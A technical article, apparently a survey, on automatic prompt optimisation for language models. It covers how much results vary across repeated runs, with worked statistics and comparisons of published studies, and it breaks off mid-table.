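# Prompt optimisation across repeated runs: whether the prompts found are stable, hold up on new data, and can support an audit

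## What prompt optimisation is and where chance enters

Prompt optimisation is the automatic search for a prompt that makes a language model score better on a task. The prompt is the text placed before each input that tells the model what to do with it. A language model is a program that computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text, and it produces an answer by picking one token after another. The probabilities depend on the prompt and on the model's weights, which are numbers that its developer set during training and that run into the billions in large models. Prompt optimisation changes only the prompt and leaves the weights as training set them.

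A search needs something to aim at. Acharya, Studans and colleagues (2026), in *SPLICE*, write the aim down in a form that suits most methods. Let $p$ be a prompt, $x$ an input, $y$ the right answer, $M(x;p)$ the model's output and $r$ a reward between 0 and 1, for instance 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. In slightly simplified notation, the quantity one would like to maximise is the expected reward over everything the task could ever present:

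$$F^*(p) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,r(M(x;p),\,y)\,\big]$$

Nobody can compute this. What a search can compute is the average over some finite batch $B$ of examples:

$$F(p;B) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B} r(M(x;p),\,y)$$

Every prompt has a true quality and a measured score, and the search can use only the score. A run is one complete search, from the start to the final prompt.

### Three kinds of search

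The first kind uses numbers instead of words. Before a model processes a text, it turns each token into a vector, a list of $e$ numbers, so a text of $n$ tokens becomes a table with $n$ rows and $e$ columns. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, add extra rows to the front of that table, 100 by default. These rows, called a soft prompt, need not correspond to any word.

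In Lester and colleagues' set-up, a run begins by filling the extra rows with initial values. The program then draws a batch of 32 labelled examples and computes how much probability the model gives to the right answers. Because the whole computation is differentiable, the program can use gradient descent to work out which way to adjust each number in the soft prompt to raise that probability. It adjusts the soft prompt, leaves the model's weights unchanged, and repeats the process with a new batch, for 30,000 steps in total. At the end it keeps the version that did best on a separate set of examples. For the largest model they used, which has 11 billion weights, a soft prompt five tokens long has only 20,480 numbers. The soft prompts are also nearly unreadable. When Lester and colleagues looked up the nearest real tokens, they often found the class labels they had used as initial values,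 but little else they could interpret.

Training a soft prompt requires access to the model's internals. A second kind of search uses only ordinary tokens, so it produces a hard prompt that anyone can paste into a text box. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ sequences of 20 tokens, so no search can try them all. Broadly, a run starts from some string, swaps tokens in it, scores the new strings on training examples, keeps those that score better, and repeats this until its budget runs out. The procedure doesn't reward good English, so the result can look like nonsense.

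The third kind hands the editing to a language model. There are then two roles to keep apart: the task model, which the prompt is for, and the proposer model, which writes new candidates. (The same model can fill both.) GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, is a prominent example. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, give the full algorithm, which begins by scoring the starting prompt on every item of a validation set and then repeats this loop:

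1. Pick a candidate from the pool to serve as parent. At first the pool holds only the starting prompt.
2. Draw a minibatch of three training examples and run the task model on them with the parent prompt. Record the outputs, the reasoning, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message or a list of documents the model failed to find.
3. Show all of this to the proposer model and ask for a better instruction.
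4. Run the new prompt on the same three examples. If the average score does not rise, throw the new prompt away.
5. If it does rise, add the new prompt to the pool and score it on every validation item.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average score on the validation set. The "Pareto" in the name refers to step 1, where GEPA chooses a parent. For each validation item, it records which candidates scored highest. It then drops any candidate that another dominates and draws the parent at random from the rest, with probability proportional to the number of items on which each has the top score. A prompt that is mediocre overall can therefore still be chosen if it solves a few items that no other prompt solves. Always choosing the candidate with the best average instead tends to trap the search around one early idea.

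The edits can be drastic. One of the test systems answers questions that require several Wikipedia articles, and one of its prompts is for writing a second search query. That prompt started as "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA replaced this with a page of advice on searching for information missing from the first documents. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question concerns the wider region, the model should search for something like the population of the Madeira archipelago in 2011. This example presumably comes from a training question that happened to be in a minibatch, since the proposer's fixed instructions include a request for "niche and domain specific factual information". Another draw of examples might have produced equally good advice that didn't mention Madeira. With GPT-4.1 Mini as the task model,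 accuracy on this benchmark rose from 38% to 69%.

### Where chance enters

A random seed is the number that starts a program's pseudo-random generator. The same seed always gives the same stream of random numbers, but fixing it doesn't control most of the sources of chance in a run.

| Where results can vary | Does the seed of the search fix it? |
|---|---|
| Initial values of a soft prompt | Yes |
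| Starting prompt of a hard-prompt search | The experimenter picks it; the seed plays no part |
| Which examples the search draws, and in what order | Yes |
| Sampling by the proposer model | Usually not |
| Sampling by the task model | Usually not |
| A judge model that scores the same answer differently | Usually not |
| Hosted models that vary even at temperature 0 | No |
| Division of the data into sets | Only if the same seed also drives the split |

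The seed governs the random draws made by the search program. In soft prompt training on one's own hardware, these account for most of the chance involved, since they set the initial values and the order of the data. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning (training that does change the weights), varied only these two things and held the rest constant. It did so because its earlier comparisons had judged one recipe worse than another for scoring lower, which assumed, without any check, that running the first recipe again would return the same score.

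The seed controls less in optimisers that rewrite instructions. *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (2026) compares three of these, MIPROv2, SIMBA and COPRO. In MIPROv2 and SIMBA, the seed determines which strategies are used to write new candidate instructions and which minibatches are used to judge them. COPRO uses no seed, but its results can still vary between runs if the model that writes its candidates samples them.

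In GEPA, the seed controls only some of the randomness. *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists minibatch sampling, the proposer's edits and the draw from the Pareto set as depending on the seed, and test scores moved by several points across its reruns with three seeds. A new seed changes the edits because the proposer is given different examples. But reusing a seed does not guarantee the same edits, even though the documentation of DSPy, a programming framework that includes GEPA, advises users to set the seed to "ensure consistent results across runs with the same configuration". In the code printed beneath that advice, as of September 2025, the seed goes to the random generator and the search engine, while the call to the proposer model passes on only the text. The same page suggests running the proposer at temperature 1.0. Once one proposal differs, the pool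 differs too, and the same random number can pick a different parent from it.

Temperature is the setting that controls how a model samples. The model gives each token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, and at temperature $T$ the probability of choosing that token is

$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) sets out. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top-scoring token, and temperature 0 conventionally means always taking that token. Agrawal and colleagues ran their task models at 0.6 and 1.0, so the same prompt could get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

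This matters most where the search decides on little evidence. In step 4 of the GEPA loop, an edited prompt enters the pool if it beats its parent on three examples. If every attempt succeeded with probability 0.6, whatever the example, the two prompts would tie with probability about 0.32, and each would win with probability about 0.34. An edit that improves nothing would therefore have roughly a one in three chance of entering the pool. Real examples are less uniform (some are so easy that every attempt succeeds), which lowers this chance, but the test is still clearly loose. The later score on the whole validation set varies less but still depends on chance.

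Some tasks, such as judging whether a reply is polite or a summary is fair, have no answer key, so experimenters often have another language model grade the output. Acharya and colleagues count the rescaled scores from such a judge among the ordinary kinds of reward. If the judge samples its verdicts, it can give the same output different scores, which adds another source of chance.

Setting every temperature to 0 only partly removes the variation between runs on a hosted model, which is one that a company runs on its own servers and rents out. Computers round when they add, so summing the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Servers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order of the sums. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), when two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and everything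 after it may then differ. The company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), says hosted models are inconsistent mainly because the load on the servers varies, which changes the batch size. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* shows that even with the one-letter prompt "x", the probabilities GPT-4.1 returned over two weeks fluctuated between identical requests. The effect on benchmark scores depends on the system, but *Stochastic CHAOS* cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy at temperature 0 varied by double-digit percentages between repeats.

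With several current models the question does not even arise, because the user has no working temperature control:

- Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature and the two related sampling settings.
- DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts a temperature and ignores it. The author of *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) sent it one prompt twice at temperature 0 and got the same final answer both times, by derivations that differed token by token and whose lengths were about 13% apart.
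- OpenAI at one time offered a seed field for its models. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) notes that its interface exposes none for GPT-5.2; the study repeated requests five times and measured the variation directly.

Hydari and Iqbal point out that people who run the model on their own machines can fix the model version, the numerical routines and the batching, none of which a seed can fix in a managed service. A cache also makes a run repeatable, because it stores each answer and returns it when the same request comes again, but it hides what a fresh call would have returned. Agrawal and colleagues used one in their code-generation experiments to keep sampling noise out of the comparison.

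The experimenter chooses the starting prompt and the division of the data before the run begins, and both can matter a good deal. *ESPO* (2026) gives every optimiser the same minimal starting prompt because some can only rewrite an existing instruction, which would otherwise make the comparison unfair. In its test with a strong starting prompt, GEPA kept appending marginal rules while accuracy stagnated. *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* tried three starting instructions and found that the choice affected some optimisers more than others, with SIMBA the least sensitive to paraphrase. For soft prompts, the corresponding choice is how to set the initial values. Lester and colleagues found that class labels worked better than random numbers in the smaller models, but that the difference vanished in the largest.

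A restart is another run with a new random seed and the same settings, including the models, the starting prompt and the data split. Running twice with the *same* seed is a separate check that needs fewer resources and reveals any variation the seed does not control.

### Three data sets and five runs

Suppose a company wants a model to label customer messages as complaints or not. Its staff have already labelled 400 messages, and the company divides these at random.

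The training set of 100 messages guides the search. The proposer model may read these messages, see which ones the task model got wrong and write rules about them. The validation set, another 100 messages, is for choosing among candidate prompts. In the arrangement Acharya and colleagues describe, the proposer never sees these messages, and the choice depends only on the candidates' scores. The company uses the test set, the remaining 200 messages, only to score the prompt after it has been chosen.

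Published work does not always separate these sets so cleanly. GEPA uses validation scores to pick parents as well as the final winner, so its validation set influences the search even though the proposer never reads it. If a user supplies no validation set, DSPy uses the training set for both purposes. Lester and colleagues used the score on each benchmark's development set to decide when to stop training and reported their results on that same set, so those results are validation scores in the sense used here. Agrawal and colleagues kept three separate sets, for example 150, 300 and 300 questions for the Wikipedia task. For another benchmark, they shuffled 368 mathematics questions once, with seed 0, and split them into equal thirds. Restarts on a fixed split like that one all use the same randomly chosen validation items, so five runs can agree with one another and still all depend on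 the quirks of those items.

In the company example, the starting prompt labels 70 of the 100 validation messages correctly. An engineer runs the search five times, changing only the seed (0 to 4), and the five selected prompts label 77, 74, 82, 78 and 79 messages correctly. One of these prompts is a short paragraph about tone, and another is a page of rules about refunds. The engineer wants to ship the prompt that scored 82, three more than the next best.

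Before doing so, the engineer needs to find out three things. The first is whether the scores agree, or whether the gap of eight messages between the best and worst runs is larger than this search should produce. The second is whether the prompts are similar in wording, or at least lead the model to give similar labels. The third is whether the best prompt works on new data.

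## Repeating the run and measuring how far the scores differ

The engineer in the complaints example has five validation scores between 74 and 82, but she can't tell from any single score whether a gap of eight is normal for this search. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* likens comparing single scores to declaring that two objects differ in length without first measuring one of them twice to check the ruler's precision. When that study repeated its fine-tuning runs, the variation between them was roughly twice as large as the error bar that papers usually quote, which accounts only for chance in the selection of test questions. The study credits earlier work with the same argument, but the practice of comparing single scores has persisted in prompt optimisation. Singh (2026) complains in *MAGE* that most earlier work reports the peak result of a single seed.

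### What to hold fixed and what to vary

To measure how much scores vary between runs, the experimenter runs the optimiser from scratch several times with the same settings, including the model versions, the budget and the rule for picking the final prompt. Each run needs fresh model calls, because a shared cache would make the runs look more alike than they are. The experimenter then scores every final prompt on the same test questions. Validation scores are good enough for a first look, but they tend to be too high because each run used them to pick its final prompt.

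How much randomness to allow between runs depends on how the result will be used. *LODESTAR* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to train a component that shapes the prompts of a fixed question-answering model, reports variation at two levels. Repeating a run with the same seed moved the average F1 score (a measure of overlap between the given and correct answers, from 0 to 1) by 0.0010. Changing the seed that builds the training data gave a standard deviation of 0.0054 over three runs. The same-seed repeat alone would have made the method look about five times steadier than it is. The larger figure is the relevant one for a team that will collect its own training examples, and such a team should also redraw the data split between runs.

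### Five runs worked through

Suppose five runs of some other search produce prompts that answer 71, 74, 69, 76 and 70% of the same 200 test questions correctly. The mean is 72. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical run lies from the mean, is

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{(-1)^2+2^2+(-3)^2+4^2+(-2)^2}{5-1}}=\sqrt{\frac{34}{4}}\approx 2.9$$

Dividing the standard deviation by $\sqrt{5}$ gives the standard error of the mean, 1.3 points. Five runs give only a rough estimate of the true standard deviation, so the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78, from Student's t distribution, instead of the 1.96 used when the true value is known. The interval is 72 plus or minus 3.6 points, or about 68.4 to 75.6.

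That interval is for the average run. A company that plans to run the search once and ship the result needs to know where a single new run might land, and the interval for that is much wider:

$$72 \pm 2.78 \times 2.9 \times \sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{5}} \approx 72 \pm 8.9$$

Both calculations assume that scores roughly follow a bell curve. Scores from searches that usually work but occasionally collapse don't, and a mean with a standard deviation would hide the collapse. Printing all five scores is easy, and the lowest (69 here) is often the one a cautious user most wants to know.

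To help judge how many runs are enough, the table gives the width of the interval for the mean and the uncertainty in the standard deviation, again assuming the scores follow a bell curve.

| Runs | 95% interval for the mean, in measured standard deviations | 95% interval for the true standard deviation, as a multiple of the measured one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | ± 9.0 | 0.45 to 32 |
| 3 | ± 2.5 | 0.52 to 6.3 |
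| 5 | ± 1.2 | 0.60 to 2.9 |
| 7 | ± 0.92 | 0.64 to 2.2 |
| 10 | ± 0.72 | 0.69 to 1.8 |
| 20 | ± 0.47 | 0.76 to 1.5 |

Two runs are close to useless for a single task. *ImproveAnyTask* (2026), which automates further training of a model rather than the search for prompts, reports standard deviations from two complete runs per setting, mostly around one or two points on its steadier benchmarks. The overall pattern may be right, since it draws on several benchmarks, but any one of those figures could be wrong by a factor of ten. Three runs are common. *SEPO* (2026), for example, reports the mean and standard deviation of scores across three optimisation seeds for each method and benchmark, all on held-out test questions. Singh recommends at least five runs. As the table shows, going from three to five halves the interval for the mean, but even with five, the true standard deviation in the worked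 example could be anywhere from 1.7 to 8.4 points.

A new run of a search can score below the lowest or above the highest score in a paper, though readers often take these as limits. If runs differ only by chance and ties are rare, a new run falls outside the range of the previous $R$ runs with probability $2/(R+1)$, which is one half after three runs and one third after five.

### Runs, questions and answers

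Scores differ for several reasons at once, and the remedies are different. Write the test score of the prompt from run $r$ as

$$S_r = \mu + a_r + b + c_r + e_r$$

Here $\mu$ is the true average accuracy of the prompts this search produces, and $a_r$ is how far the true accuracy of the prompt from run $r$ is above or below $\mu$. The next two terms come from the choice of test questions. The term $b$ is how easy the test set is for all the prompts, and $c_r$ is how well it suits the prompt from run $r$ in particular. The last term, $e_r$, is random variation in the task model's answers.

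| Source of variation | More runs | More test questions | More answers per question | Visible as spread between runs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real differences between prompts ($a_r$) | Help | No effect | No effect | Yes |
| Test set easy or hard for every prompt ($b$) | No effect | Help | No effect | No |
| Test set suits one prompt more than another ($c_r$) | Help | Help | No effect | Yes |
| Luck in the answers ($e_r$) | Help | Help | Help | Yes |

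With $R$ runs, $n$ questions and $K$ answers to each question, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the average score is

$$\frac{V_a}{R}+\frac{V_b}{n}+\frac{V_c}{Rn}+\frac{V_e}{RnK}$$

where $V_a$ is the variance between prompts and the other three are variances per question. The squared standard deviation between runs estimates something else:

$$V_a+\frac{V_c}{n}+\frac{V_e}{nK}$$

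$V_b$ is missing from the second formula. If the 200 test questions happen to be easy, all five prompts score too high, and this error doesn't show up in the spread between their scores.

In the worked example this hidden part may well be the largest. One prompt with 72% accuracy on 200 questions has a sampling error of $\sqrt{0.72 \times 0.28/200}$, or 3.2 points. If the five prompts mostly fail on the same questions, averaging over runs hardly reduces that error. Combining it with the 1.3 points from the runs gives about 3.4, or an interval of roughly plus or minus 7. The narrower interval of plus or minus 3.6 estimates what more runs would average on these same 200 questions. That is usually good enough for comparing two optimisers on one test set, because $b$ raises or lowers both scores alike, but it is too narrow for predicting accuracy on next month's data.

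The term $c_r$ is relevant to the engineer's gap of eight. Her five scores (77, 74, 82, 78 and 79) also have a standard deviation of 2.9. Suppose her five prompts are equally good and any two of them give different results, one right and one wrong, on 20 of the 100 messages. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20}$, about 4.5 messages, and the gap between the best and worst of five would average a little over seven. A gap of eight is therefore not unusual, and her scores alone don't show that any of the prompts is better than the others. She can check the figure of 20 by counting how often her prompts give different results.

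Using more questions reduces this part of the spread. *p1* (2026) splits the variance of rewards into a part between prompts and a part between responses to the same prompt, and finds that the part between prompts falls as the dataset grows. It suggests this is because a prompt that helps with one example may hurt with another, so prompts score nearly the same over a large, varied set. This makes the final scores steadier but gives the search less signal for choosing between prompts. In that study, prompt optimisation worked better when the examples were similar.

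Random variation in the model's answers is the easiest source of score differences to isolate. The experimenter scores one prompt several times on the same questions and measures how much the scores vary, without running a new search.

### Soft prompts

The most detailed evidence on soft prompts comes from *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), which adapts a vision-language model with 8 billion weights to unfamiliar kinds of images, such as thermal camera pictures and photographs of wood defects. The soft prompt has one to three vectors, and each task supplies ten labelled images for training. The score is mean average precision, which measures how well the model finds and labels objects on a scale from 0 to 100. The study retrained the soft prompt from three seeds on nine datasets, and did the same with LoRA, a method that trains small additional matrices alongside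 the model's own weights, configured here with 174.6 million trainable numbers. Every method scored close to zero on one dataset. The results for the other eight follow.

| Dataset | No soft prompt | Soft prompt, three runs | Standard deviation, soft prompt | Standard deviation, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aerial-airport | 4.4 | 7.98, 6.45, 8.10 | 0.92 | 1.84 |
| actions | 2.9 | 3.94, 5.40, 3.93 | 0.84 | 0.40 (two runs) |
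| all-elements | 10.6 | 11.59, 6.81, 14.97 | 4.10 | 0.37 |
| defect-detection | 4.9 | 7.97, 5.52, 5.45 | 1.43 | 0.48 |
| flir-camera-objects | 9.3 | 16.55, 16.96, 7.00 | 5.64 | 0.15 |
| lacrosse-object-detection | 14.2 | 24.10, 11.02, 13.24 | 7.00 | 1.42 |
| new-defects-in-wood | 5.9 | 10.97, 12.37, 9.42 | 1.47 | 2.12 |
| wb-prova | 27.6 | 28.80, 13.74, 19.64 | 7.59 | 1.80 |

According to the study's summary, the soft prompt's spread was on average 7.9 times LoRA's. That figure is the mean of eight ratios, including one of 36.9 for the thermal camera images. The median ratio is about 3.6, and on two datasets LoRA was the less stable method. LoRA's runs on the thermal images agreed so closely because they were all bad, averaging 5.0 against 9.3 for the untouched model. Still, the soft prompts were clearly less stable on most of the datasets.

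Almost none of this spread came from scoring. Rescoring the same trained soft prompts with new generation seeds gave an average standard deviation of 0.17 points. The spread also didn't follow the size of the test set. The thermal dataset had the most test images (500) and one of the largest relative spreads, while aerial-airport had the fewest images (34) and the smallest relative spread.

The first score in each row comes from the seed used for the paper's main experiments, which makes the method look better than the new seeds do. (The wb-prova row needs caution, because the soft prompt that scored 28.80 there scored only 12 to 13 on re-evaluation, apparently under a different image setting.) Over the other seven datasets, the original seed averaged 11.9, the two new seeds averaged 9.2 and 8.9, and the model without a soft prompt averaged 7.5. The gain from the soft prompt therefore fell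 from 4.4 points to 1.8 and 1.4. Four of the 14 new runs scored below the model without a soft prompt, while none of the original seven did. The original seed may have had an advantage, because the study made its design choices by comparing single runs. LoRA averaged 10.1 over its own runs on these datasets and the soft prompts averaged 10.0, so the paper's claim that the two methods are about equally accurate still holds.

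Soft prompts can be much steadier than this. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) trained soft prompts of 32 vectors to make a model grade chatbot replies for bias, toxicity and personalisation as human annotators would. They measured agreement with the humans by Krippendorff's $\alpha$, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. With Qwen 3.5 9B, the standard deviation over three seeds was at most 0.015 for every quality graded and every method of setting the initial values. With Llama 3.2 1B it reached 0.09, and the soft prompts for bias that started from random values were, in the paper's words, "highly unstable".

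Janusko and colleagues find that stability generally increases with model size. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because the unstable vision-language model had 8 billion weights, nearly as many as the stable judge. *Your Model Already Knows* attributes the instability to the very small number of trainable values, which it says lets different seeds settle on different solutions. But the judges' soft prompts also had very few trainable values, at least compared with LoRA. The amount of data seems at least as likely a cause, since the judges had 9,615 training examples and the vision tasks had ten images. Neither study varied the amount of data while holding the rest constant, so this remains a guess.

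### Instruction optimisers with a large spread

Singh's framework, MAGE, adds components such as a memory of earlier prompts to the GEPA loop. He ran MAGE and his own implementation of GEPA from five seeds each on multi-step arithmetic, with 30 training problems, 50 test problems and GPT-4o mini as the task model. GEPA's prompts averaged 34.0% with a standard deviation of 7.0 points. MAGE's averaged 46.4% with a standard deviation of 7.3 points, and its best run reached 60%. A version with only the memory added had a standard deviation of 12.5 points, largely because one run scored 68%.

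Singh's data also allow a rough split of GEPA's spread into luck in the answers and differences between the prompts. He scored the starting prompt five times on the same 50 problems at temperature 0 and got 62.4% with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, which reflects only luck in the answers because no search took place. Subtracting that variance from GEPA's leaves a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{7.0^2-2.7^2}$, or 6.5 points, for differences between the prompts. However, both optimisers ended up well below the starting prompt, so this estimate comes from a search that made the prompt worse.

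Singh's claim that raising the number of candidates per round from three to five multiplied the "variance" by 3.7 should be treated with caution. The figure is a ratio of standard deviations, 17.5 to 4.7, and he calls the larger one preliminary because it comes from only three seeds. The paper's mean of 55.6% also doesn't fit three runs on 50 problems, which can average 55.3% or 56.0% but nothing in between.

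Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SPEAR*, ran three optimisers seven times each on prompts for a judge model, which checks whether a recruiting assistant has correctly extracted details from a recruiter's request. SPEAR is an optimiser that can write and run its own code to analyse errors. The paper compares it with GEPA and with TextGrad, which turns written criticism into edits. The score is Cohen's $\kappa$, the judge's agreement with human labels beyond what chance would produce:

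$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. The paper gives standard errors, which have to be multiplied by $\sqrt{7}$ to get the spread between runs.

| Task | SPEAR: mean $\kappa$ (standard deviation) | GEPA | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsound inference | 0.900 (0.03) | 0.873 (0.04) | 0.640 (0.02) |
| Employment type | 0.562 (0.18) | 0.461 (0.11) | −0.047 (0.09) |
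| Job location | 0.483 (0.12) | 0.260 (0.09) | 0.159 (0.05) |

These are validation scores, so their spread is measured on data the search itself uses. On job location, a separate comparison with one run each gave SPEAR 0.254 and GEPA 0.218, a gap of 0.04, whereas the seven-run averages differ by 0.22. The SPEAR run in the paper's case study reached 0.76. Someone who saw only the case study would judge SPEAR very differently from someone who saw only the single-run comparison. Over the three tasks, SPEAR beat GEPA in 122 of the 147 possible pairings of a SPEAR run with a GEPA run, so a study with one run of each would have failed to put SPEAR ahead about one time in six.

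The other sources of variation are just as large here. Lu and colleagues estimate that, with about 130 labelled rows, the choice of rows creates an uncertainty of about plus or minus 0.17 for one run. They also scored finished prompts three times on 65 rows with GPT-4o at temperature 0. Several prompts got the same $\kappa$ to two decimals each time, but one TextGrad prompt had a standard deviation of 0.28. Collecting more answers per row would have been the right remedy for that prompt, rather than running a new search.

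### Instruction optimisers with a small spread

*ESPO* reruns each optimiser with three seeds on seven benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the task model, and each benchmark has 70 training examples and 500 test items. GEPA's standard deviation ranged from 0.5 points on school arithmetic to 2.4 on fact-checking that draws on several documents, while ESPO's ranged from 0.4 to 1.6. The paper attributes this lower range to how ESPO picks its winner. ESPO resamples the 30 validation examples 20 times and keeps the candidate that comes first most often.

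The paper averages the standard deviations from seven benchmarks, giving 1.81 for GEPA and 1.16 for ESPO. These figures overstate how much the seven-benchmark average score would vary between runs, because a high score on one benchmark partly cancels a low score on another. If the benchmarks vary independently, the right figures are nearer 0.7 and 0.5. ESPO leads GEPA by 3.8 points, so this correction strengthens the paper's conclusion that the lead is larger than the noise. There is some reason to treat the exact figures loosely, because the paper gives an average of 37.57% for the unoptimised prompt on tweets, which three runs of 500 right-or-wrong answers cannot produce. The nearest possible averages are 37.53% and 37.60%.

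*Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* ran MIPROv2 and SIMBA with three seeds each on deciding whether a table supports a claim. The task model, Qwen3-32B, reasoned step by step. Across four test sets and two measures (accuracy and F1), the gap between an optimiser's best and worst seed was under two points in 13 of 16 cases. The paper concludes that the optimisers "are not highly sensitive" to the seed.

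The gains were just as small as the differences between seeds, though. Averaged over the three seeds, the change in accuracy relative to the starting instruction ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 2.1, while the gap between seeds ranged from 0.5 to 2.1. A spread of one or two points matters little for a rough estimate of how well the model will do, but it is large when judging whether the optimiser helped.

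Three seeds also turned out to be too few to fix the range. The study's main results include another MIPROv2 score on each test set, with the same model, starting instruction and training data. All four accuracies fall outside the range of the three seeds. On the benchmark TabFact, for example, the seeds gave 85.2 to 86.5% and the main result is 86.9%. (The four scores belong to one prompt, so they are not four independent surprises.)

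### Why the spreads differ so much

Part of the disagreement comes from the units. About 78% of the labels in SPEAR's job location task belong to one class. If the judge's verdicts split in the same proportion, chance agreement is $0.78^2+0.22^2$, or 0.66, and one percentage point of agreement changes $\kappa$ by about 0.03. SPEAR's standard deviation of 0.12 then corresponds to about four percentage points, or five rows out of 130. That is still more than *ESPO* found on any benchmark, but the difference is smaller than it first appears.

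The task affects how far scores differ between runs. In Singh's experiments, GEPA's standard deviation was 7.0 points on arithmetic and 2.4 on logic puzzles, with the same task model and equal numbers of training and test problems. Lu and colleagues say that SPEAR's variance grows with task difficulty. Their easiest task had by far the smallest spread, but the task of middling difficulty had the largest. The spread may depend more on how much room scores have to move than on difficulty. For example, GEPA averaged 96.6% on *ESPO*'s arithmetic benchmark, and scores that close to the maximum cannot vary much.

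A larger test set reduces only the parts of the spread that come from questions and answers. Going from Singh's 50 problems to *ESPO*'s 500 divides those parts by $\sqrt{10}$, about 3.2. Even if they made up all of Singh's 7.0-point spread, it would fall to 2.2 points, still far above the 0.5 that *ESPO* found for GEPA on arithmetic. In the fact-verification study, TabFact has 8,609 test claims, enough to make the effect of question choice very small. The seeds still differed by 1.3 points with each optimiser, so those prompts do differ in quality. On the study's smallest test set, with 180 claims, the MIPROv2 seeds differed by 0.5 points, the equivalent of one claim.

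Scores seem to vary less between runs with stronger task models, but in these studies the stronger models were also tested with more data and on easier benchmarks. When Singh switched from GPT-4o mini to Llama 3.1 8B, GEPA's standard deviation on arithmetic fell from 7.0 to 3.1 points. GEPA's prompts scored about 71% in the Llama experiment, which had only three seeds, 12 training problems and 30 test problems. On one seed, GEPA and MAGE produced exactly the same prompt. Singh attributes this to Llama already doing well with the starting prompt, which left the two searches little room to diverge.

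The effect of the search budget is harder to assess, because none of these studies repeated a search at several budgets with enough runs. Singh allowed three rounds with three candidates each, and GEPA in the SPEAR experiments had 400 to 500 scored examples per run. A short search plausibly depends more on its first lucky or unlucky edit.

Finally, the studies differed in which sources of randomness they included. Singh fixed the split between training and test problems before he began, and Lu and colleagues used the same two batches of labelled rows throughout. Their spreads are large, but they leave out the variation that comes from how the examples are split. A team that repeats either search on its own examples should expect its results to vary more.

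## Comparing the prompts that separate runs find

The engineer can't tell her five prompts apart by their scores, though one is a short paragraph about tone and another is a page of rules about refunds. Whether the runs found the same prompt depends on what she means by "the same". Two prompts can have the same wording (or the same numbers, if they are soft prompts), give the same instructions in different words, or lead the model to the same answers on the same messages, even if their text differs. Unless the prompts are exact copies, a match in one of these senses doesn't guarantee a match in another.

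### Wording and instructions

The simplest measure of shared wording is word overlap. If one prompt has 50 words, another has 70, and they have 30 in common, their F1 score is 2 × 30 / (50 + 70), or 0.5. Word overlap misses paraphrases. To catch those, an experimenter can use an embedding model to turn each prompt into a vector and measure the angle between the vectors. But then all prompts about customer complaints will look alike, including two that give opposite advice about refunds. The similarity score means little without a comparison, such as how close each prompt is to the starting prompt.

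*Beyond the Answer* (2026), which used GEPA on algebra and science questions, found that the embeddings of successive prompts tended to drift in a consistent direction. But the prompts also roughly doubled in length and changed from stating the task to guiding the model through it, so the drift may reflect style as much as content.

For two soft prompts $p$ and $q$ with $L$ vectors each, the corresponding measure is the average squared distance between matching vectors:

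$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\lVert p_i-q_i\rVert^2$$

The distance between two trained soft prompts has no natural scale either, so it is useful to compare it with the distance between their initial values. If the prompts end up about as far apart as they began, the final distance mostly reflects where they started.

Comparing instructions requires a reader, who lists every rule that occurs in any of the prompts (such as "a request for a refund counts as a complaint" or "ignore politeness") and marks which prompts contain it. A second reader does the same independently, and neither should know the prompts' scores. The similarity of two prompts is the number of rules they share divided by the number that occur in either. If one prompt has 8 rules, another has 10, and 6 are common to both, the similarity is 6/12, or 0.5. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) similarly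 sorts the edits made during a search into families and examines which families are associated with better or worse scores on which tasks. It does this partly because two optimisers can achieve similar average gains through quite different kinds of edit.

A prompt can also contain a rule that doesn't have its intended effect. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, ran GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad with three seeds each. On the two question-answering tasks, the starting prompt contained requirements that the score ignored, such as citing sources and replying with only a single JSON object (a structured data format). A program searched the optimised prompts for each requirement's key phrase and found it in 61 of 63 cases. In 27 of those 61, the outputs met the requirement less often than before optimisation. Han and Kim point out that a phrase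 search also can't detect a later sentence that weakens or contradicts the phrase. This is a good reason to compare the runs' answers as well as their prompts.

### Two prompts that both score 80%

Suppose two prompts each label 80 of the same 100 messages correctly, and there are only two possible labels. Each prompt gets 20 messages wrong. Let $k$ be the number of messages that both get wrong. On those messages they agree, since there is only one wrong label to give. Each prompt is alone in its error on $20-k$ messages, so they disagree on

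$$(20-k)+(20-k)=40-2k$$

messages.

| Both wrong | Only the first wrong | Only the second wrong | Both right | Disagreements |
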